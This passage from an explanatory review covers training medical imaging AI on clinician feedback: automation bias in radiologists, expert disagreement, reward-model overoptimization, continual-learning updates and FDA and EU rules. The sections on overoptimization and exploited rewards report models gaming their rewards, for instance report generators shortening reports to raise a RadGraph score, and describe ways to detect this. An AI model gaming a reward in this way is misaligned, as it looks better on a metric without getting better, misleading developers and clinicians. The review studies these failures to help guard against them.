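Asking clinicians to check a few random cases would reveal some of these mistakes but would be slow to find the rare ones. If they checked a random 2% of 5,000 cases, they would see 100 outlines, and a condition that makes up 1% of cases would appear about once.

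### Feedback from routine work

Clinicians already judge AI output as part of their jobs, and a hospital can record those judgements with little extra effort. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Mayo Clinic, which uses 17 imaging algorithms of its own. For four of them, radiologists review the results in a viewer with buttons for "accept", "rework" and "reject". Accepted results go to the image archive, and results marked for rework go to a specialist for correction.

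Button presses are an imperfect record of whether the algorithm was right. Radiologists often reject a result because the scan is too noisy to measure, so a rejection can be weak evidence about the algorithm. They can also read and use a result without pressing anything. In one week, the number of responses for a body-composition algorithm rose sharply because a new user, who wanted the kidney-stone results, was pressing the wrong buttons. A training program would have treated those clicks as expert judgements.

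Corrected outlines are more informative. For three algorithms, Mayo Clinic keeps the final, human-corrected outlines to investigate failures and build datasets for future models.

The AI outlines also seem to save time for the specialists who correct them. For arteries in the head and neck, the median turnaround was 19 minutes when the algorithm produced an outline and 44 minutes when it failed and the specialists had to start from scratch. But it failed mostly on scans with large images and thin slices, which may take longer to outline anyway, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

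### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Suppose 10% of a model's outlines are wrong. One radiologist accepts 98% of the correct outlines and 20% of the wrong ones. Among the outlines she accepts, the share that is wrong is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.98} = 2.2\%$$

A second radiologist accepts 96% of the correct outlines and 86% of the wrong ones. Of the outlines he accepts, 9.1% are wrong, barely below the 10% before his review. The first radiologist accepts 90% of all outlines and the second 95%, so their records look similar. Refusals are more informative. The chance that an outline is wrong rises from 10% to 82% when the first radiologist refuses it, but only to 28% when the second does.

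An error is recorded as a correction only if the clinician sees the right part of the scan, notices the error, thinks it worth fixing and marks it. An unmarked region may still contain an error, because any of these steps can fail. "Accept" may mean only that the result is good enough for the immediate purpose, such as a rough estimate of kidney volume.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from overrides, cases where a clinician departs from the AI's recommendation. Each override gives a preference pair, as an edit to a drafted report does. The paper sorts overrides by cause, because each cause calls for a different response. The examples in the table apply its categories to radiology.

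| Cause | Example | What training should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The radiologist knows about an operation that is not in the model's input | The information the model receives |
| Judgement | She sees the same image and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | She agrees, but has no time to act on it today | Nothing |
| Protocol | A hospital rule requires another test first | The description of the setting |
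| Capability | She has never used the recommended technique and refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only the second kind is a preference in the usual sense. The proposal uses the Bradley–Terry model, but multiplies the difference in reward by a factor that grows with the clinician's estimated skill $\kappa$:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big)$$

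Here $r$ is the recommendation and $a'$ is the clinician's alternative. If the alternative is better by 1 point, a skilled clinician with a factor of 2 should choose it 88% of the time, and an inexperienced one with a factor of 0.2 only 55% of the time. Overrides by the inexperienced clinician therefore change the reward model less. Without this adjustment, the system could stop making a good but difficult recommendation because many clinicians did not feel able to follow it. The paper also describes a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, and calls such acceptance "nearly uninformative".

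Clinicians do not say why they override the program, so it has to infer the reason. It may treat justified disagreement as lack of skill and then give less weight to the people who noticed its errors. Patient outcomes could help distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, designed the method for chronic diseases such as heart failure, where the same clinician makes many decisions about the same patients and later sees the results. Radiologists, however, often never learn the outcome. The company has not yet reported tests of the method, and none of its examples involve imaging.

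### What radiologists say they would fill in

A hospital could learn more by asking clinicians why they disagree with the AI, if they had time to answer. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI for chest X-rays every day. The radiologists wanted to mark a result as right or wrong, show where the error was and optionally add a short comment. They particularly wanted to report recurring mistakes, such as flagging a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead as disease.

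The AI experts wanted more detail, including the type of error and its cause, but they also knew that doctors would not use a slow form. One pointed out that one extra click becomes 100 clicks for a doctor who does the task 100 times. The radiologists averaged about 31 chest X-rays a day. At four seconds each, marking every result right or wrong would take about two minutes a day. If showing the location and writing a comment took 20 seconds, doing so for every X-ray would take about ten minutes a day, but much less if done only for the errors.

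The interviews also give reason for caution about AI results that doctors accept. One radiologist said that some doctors accept the AI's answer even when it is wrong because they are afraid to argue with it, and another thought new graduates were more likely to trust it without question. These are opinions about colleagues, and the study did not observe anyone entering feedback.

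## When clinician feedback misleads training

Experiments have measured the deference that the Thai radiologists described. A clinician who defers to a wrong output adds the error to the training data with an expert's approval.

### Corrections that repeat the AI's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw each mammogram with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows the percentage of mammograms they rated correctly.

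| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

If a hospital retrained a system on ratings like these, inexperienced readers would give correct labels for about 20 of every 100 wrong suggestions, and very experienced readers for about 46. Many of the other labels would probably repeat the system's error.

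The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 was also high. Readers might trust a more accurate product more, and so miss a larger share of its rarer mistakes.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study from July 2026 in which ten readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. However, only 14 of the cases were cancers that the tool had missed, and the unaided reading always came first.

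Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully at these missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The same readers coped better with false alarms. On healthy cases that the tool had marked, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Less experienced readers may not cope as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Omissions may therefore be a greater danger for training than false marks, at least with experienced clinicians, who can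 delete a false mark but have no mark to prompt them when the tool misses a finding.

Automation bias does not appear in every setting. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and a system trained on those decisions would learn to miss such cancers.

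No comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong suggestions during live scanning, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. These reader studies also didn't test corrections to outlines, but a simple example shows what anchoring on a draft could do. Suppose a model draws a tumour's edge 10 mm too far out, and a clinician who would have drawn it correctly from scratch moves it only 4 mm inward. A model that learns this correction perfectly is still 6 mm out. If she again moves the edge 40% of the way, the error falls to 3.6 mm. Further rounds could remove the remaining error, but if she accepts any error under 4 mm, it will stay at 3.6 mm.

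The error can also disappear from the test results. If the hospital made its test outlines by correcting the original model's drafts, that model would appear to be 4 mm out instead of 10.

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians answer before they see the AI's output. This gives up the time saved by starting from a draft, so a hospital might do it for only a random 5% of cases. It could also use those cases to measure how strongly the draft influences corrections. In the example, outlines drawn from scratch would differ from the model's by 10 mm and corrected outlines by 4 mm, so 60% of the error remains after correction.

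Other remedies let clinicians keep seeing the AI's answer. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Warnings may not be enough, since *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

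Asking why a clinician changed an answer can help a developer decide what to train on. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a mammogram's category gave varied reasons, including a finding they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mainly cited trust in the AI. A training program that treated this extra confidence as new evidence would count the AI's opinion twice.

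### When experts disagree with one another

Clinicians who work without AI still give conflicting feedback. For a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, four radiologists marked the nodules on each scan, then saw one another's anonymous marks and could revise their own. Armato and colleagues reported in 2011 that 2,669 lesions were marked as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one radiologist, but only 928 (35%) by all four.

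Experts also differ on where a lesion ends. For brain tumours, Menze and colleagues reported in 2015 that Dice scores between different people's outlines ranged from 74% to 85%, depending on the part of the tumour. The outlining agents described earlier scored 88% to 91% against stored outlines. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent can match a stored outline more closely than two experts match each other. Further gains may then come from the agent learning the habits of whoever drew the outline.

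Averaging can turn such disagreement into a standard that nobody holds. Imagine that half the doctors in a radiotherapy department outline only the visible tumour, while the other half add a 10 mm margin. Each doctor penalises an outline by the square of its distance from their own standard. For a margin of $m$ millimetres, the average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10-m)^2$$

Suppose half the doctors prefer a margin of 0 mm and half prefer 10 mm, and each lowers an outline's rating by the square of its distance in millimetres from the margin they prefer. The average penalty is 50 for a margin of 0 or 10 mm but only 25 for 5 mm, so a reward model trained to predict the average rating would favour 5 mm. If doctors accept only outlines within 2 mm of the margin they prefer, none of them would accept the result.

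If clinicians could only accept or reject an output, none would approve the compromise, so an agent rewarded for approval would pick one side. If clinicians were split 60 to 40, it would always pick the majority's side.

One way to combine several raters is to estimate how reliable each of them is. STAPLE, which Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004, alternates between estimating the true outline and estimating each rater's sensitivity and specificity. To see the effect, suppose a voxel is equally likely to be tumour or healthy tissue. One rater with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% marks it as tumour, and two raters with 60% for both mark it as healthy. The odds of tumour are

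$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4$$

so the probability is 80%, although the majority voted the other way.

This works if there is one right answer and some raters find it more often. In the radiotherapy example, STAPLE would treat a minority with a different policy as inaccurate. A better model for that case gives each group its own reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) + \delta_k(x,y)$$

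The shared part $r$ captures what everyone agrees on, such as not outlining the wrong organ, and $\delta_k$ captures the preferences of group $k$. A penalty on large values of $\delta_k$ keeps the model from fitting every careless mark as a group preference. The hospital then has to choose which group's reward to use.

That choice is easier if the groups differ because they need the outline for different purposes. The program can then take the purpose as an input, which also works for a clinician who has never given feedback. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* recommends representing the disagreement, asking a task-specific question or deferring to adjudication when several outlines are plausible. All of these need the original ratings, so developers should store each rating instead of only the average.

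### Why a learned reward helps at first and then harms

Even when experts agree, training can exploit a reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges because human judgements would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised outputs against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

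The simplest form of optimisation they tested, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial benefit and $\beta$ the later harm. The table shows the curve for illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

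| Outputs to choose from | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

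Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If true reward and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, outputs that score 2 points above average have an expected true reward only 1 point above average. Higher-scoring outputs would still be better on average, so the true reward would never fall as scores rose. The fall must have another cause, such as larger errors on outputs unlike those the experts judged.

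The usual KL penalty did not prevent this. At any given distance from the original model, the true reward was about the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

More feedback does allow more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

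$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given case. If $p$ is 1%, the limit is 2.5$\sigma$ with 1,000 comparisons and 3.9$\sigma$ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much expert work raises the limit by 58%. The useful KL divergence rises from about 3.0 to 7.6, and allowing more divergence than this risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

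The formula's shape closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a 70-billion-parameter model again simulated the human feedback. A developer of report-writing models would not know the value of $p$, so the result is more useful as a warning against heavy optimisation on little feedback than for calculating a setting. Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

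The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO when GPT-4 was the judge, and the pattern remained after correcting for length.

### Exploited rewards in medical imaging

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, training on the RadGraph reward slightly improved the reward but made the reports much shorter and lowered their scores on other metrics. The RadGraph score rose from 19.0 to 20.1, while the average report shrank from 207 characters to 93. The pooled CheXbert score fell from 49.0 to 34.1, and the GREEN score fell from 29.1 to 23.5. Training the same model on RadCliQ instead raised CheXbert to 57.0 and GREEN to 32.7. The rise in GREEN is better evidence of improvement because GREEN was not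 part of the RadCliQ reward.

A reward can also teach a model one hospital's way of labelling. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model on 2,000 written explanations, then used GRPO on 1,000 images to reward it for matching stored labels. GRPO raised the average F1 score from 0.282 to 0.346 on the CheXpert collection, which uses the same 14 categories as the training data. The score fell from 0.299 to 0.243 on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection that was labelled using a different method. Berger and colleagues conclude that GRPO fitted the model to the labelling convention instead of to features that carry over between hospitals.

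The contrast is weaker when the two tests are compared on the same categories. The NIH test covered only nine of them, and on those nine the CheXpert score rose only from 0.264 to 0.274. About two thirds of the overall CheXpert gain came from lung opacity, which the NIH test left out. The NIH score before any of this training was also 0.243, so GRPO may just have undone the benefit of the explanations. Each test had about 500 images, so some scores for rare conditions depend on very few patients.

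Preference pairs can accidentally reward a writing style. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes training in which the reference answer was always preferred. Reference answers were often shorter than the model's own, so the model learned to copy their length without becoming more accurate. The remedy is again to build both answers in a pair from the model's own outputs.

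### Catching exploitation early

A developer can look for harm in the cases where the reward has risen. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They calculate how often a judge says the model exploited the reward among cases where the new answer earned a higher reward. If this share is higher than the share across all cases, the reward gains are concentrated on bad answers.

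They tested this outside medicine, on models that decide whether to answer questions about images or refuse them as unsafe. When the reward depended only on the form of the answer, the smallest model exploited it in 42.6% of cases. Adding a check against reference answers reduced the rate to 25.5%. A further check for keywords about the image raised the rate to 27.7%, so a more detailed reward is not always safer. The judge was a larger AI model, but radiologists could use the same approach and focus their limited time on the drafts whose reward had risen most.

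Another safeguard is to return to an earlier version of the model. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports, using the word-overlap score BLEU-4 as the reward. At fixed intervals, they reset the model to the version with the best validation score. That score included RadGraph, so it did not simply repeat the reward. But it also included measures of language similarity, on which a report could score higher without being more accurate.

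Using a different model for evaluation helps for the same reason. *CRAFT* (2026) did this for synthetic medical images, but acknowledges that evaluation models can have their own biases. Two doctors also assessed some of its chest X-rays. Occasional blind ratings by clinicians during training would show more directly when the true reward stopped rising.

### What simulated experts leave out

A simulated expert does not get tired, defer to the AI or follow a school of practice unless someone programs it to. Comparisons with real users by Marinov and colleagues and by Teegavarapu and colleagues show that such differences can distort methods' scores and rankings.

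Random mistakes make a simulated expert less perfect, but real experts often make the same mistakes as each other. If readers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, a majority vote of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a vote of five 5.8%. If all five have seen the same misleading AI output, they may make the same mistake, which the vote will not correct. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law also held with noisy preferences, but the noise was random and independent.

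Readers make more mistakes as they tire, so errors depend on the order of the cases. A reader might be wrong 5% of the time in the first hour and 15% in the third. If the program always puts the hardest cases last, those cases will get the worst labels. A simulated expert with a constant error rate of 10% would not reproduce this pattern. Shuffling the cases spreads the errors more evenly. Repeating some cases in a later session measures the reader's consistency, and might have explained the shift in the share of cell images judged plausible in Sun and colleagues' study.

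Simulated users also prioritise errors differently from clinicians, because most click on the largest error. If an outline includes 5 ml of harmless tissue and misses 0.2 ml of tumour beside the spinal cord, these simulated users will correct the 5 ml first, whereas a radiotherapy specialist would probably start with the tumour. Weighting errors by clinical harm would make the simulated corrections more like the specialist's, but specialists would first have to supply the weights.

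Studies with real people can have a similar weakness. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* points out that the 16 imaging researchers who tested ScribblePrompt, an interactive outlining tool, saw the target outlines. The test therefore measured how efficiently they could reproduce a known answer, but not whether they would have drawn the same boundary without seeing the target.

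The best available check is a small study in which clinicians use the same software as the simulated expert, without seeing the correct answer. Developers can then adjust the simulation to match one group of clinicians and test it on another, as Marinov and colleagues did. The study needs to be repeated for each new task, because people who click accurately on a large liver may be less accurate on a faint tumour.

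### How one correction reaches other patients

If a system keeps learning after its release, a wrong correction can affect patients whom the clinician never saw, because the same weights process every scan. Take a very simple nodule detector that multiplies two image features by weights and adds the results to get the log-odds of a nodule. A correction changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p-y)\,x$$

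where $x$ is the pair of features, $p$ the predicted probability, $y$ the clinician's label and $\eta$ the step size.

Patient A has feature values of 1 and 2, and the detector correctly gives a 90% chance of a nodule. A radiologist wrongly labels the finding as harmless. With a step size of 0.5, the weights fall by 0.45 and 0.90, and A's probability drops to 49%. Patient B has feature values of 1 and 1 and a real nodule, which the detector had rated 70% likely. The new weights lower B's probability to 38%, although nobody gave feedback on B's scan. A real update would usually be much smaller, but a mistake that clinicians repeat would push the weights in the same direction each time.

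*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* argues that updates should be reversible rather than fast. It also proposes that a system should apply what it learns from a correction to other cases only if different readers reproduce the correction. If two readers each make a particular mistake 10% of the time, and do so independently, both will make it only 1% of the time. Their mistakes are independent only if the second reader sees neither the first correction nor the AI's output. Requiring a second reader takes more expert time and could exclude a sound correction that only a subspecialist would make.

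Before releasing an update, the developer can test it on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases that never enters training. Clinicians should label these cases without seeing the AI's output. The set also has to be large enough to detect a meaningful drop in performance. With 50 cancers and a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 5-point fall could easily look like chance. Checking which cancers the old version found and the new one misses is more informative than comparing their overall sensitivities. The developer also needs recent cases, because a frozen set cannot show how the update performs on scanners the hospital bought after the set was collected.

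A staged release limits the harm from errors that the test set misses. The new version can first run in the background while clinicians keep using the old one. If the two versions disagree on 3% of 2,000 scans, experts need to review only 60. The hospital can then use the new version in one department before using it everywhere.

Rollback means restoring the previous version of the model, so the developer has to keep the old weights and a record of the corrections that went into each update. The hospital also needs to know which version read each scan, because restoring the old weights does not correct reports that doctors have already acted on.

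### Rules for systems that change

Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) say in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* that research has not adequately addressed some questions, including how to regulate systems that adapt through human feedback. The United States and the European Union have relevant rules, but these mainly suit changes that the manufacturer planned in advance.

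In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the legal power to authorise predetermined change control plans, and the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a plan when it applies to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance and release updates. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The plans are optional and the guidance is not binding.

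A plan could cover retraining on radiologists' corrections every few months, with a fixed test that each update must pass. Writing a plan for a system that changed after every click would be much harder, because the manufacturer would have to show in advance that each change would be safe.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

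If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the Act also requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This can happen when clinicians correct an AI's drafts and the system trains on the results. As with the FDA's plans, changes that the manufacturer specified in the original assessment do not require a new assessment.
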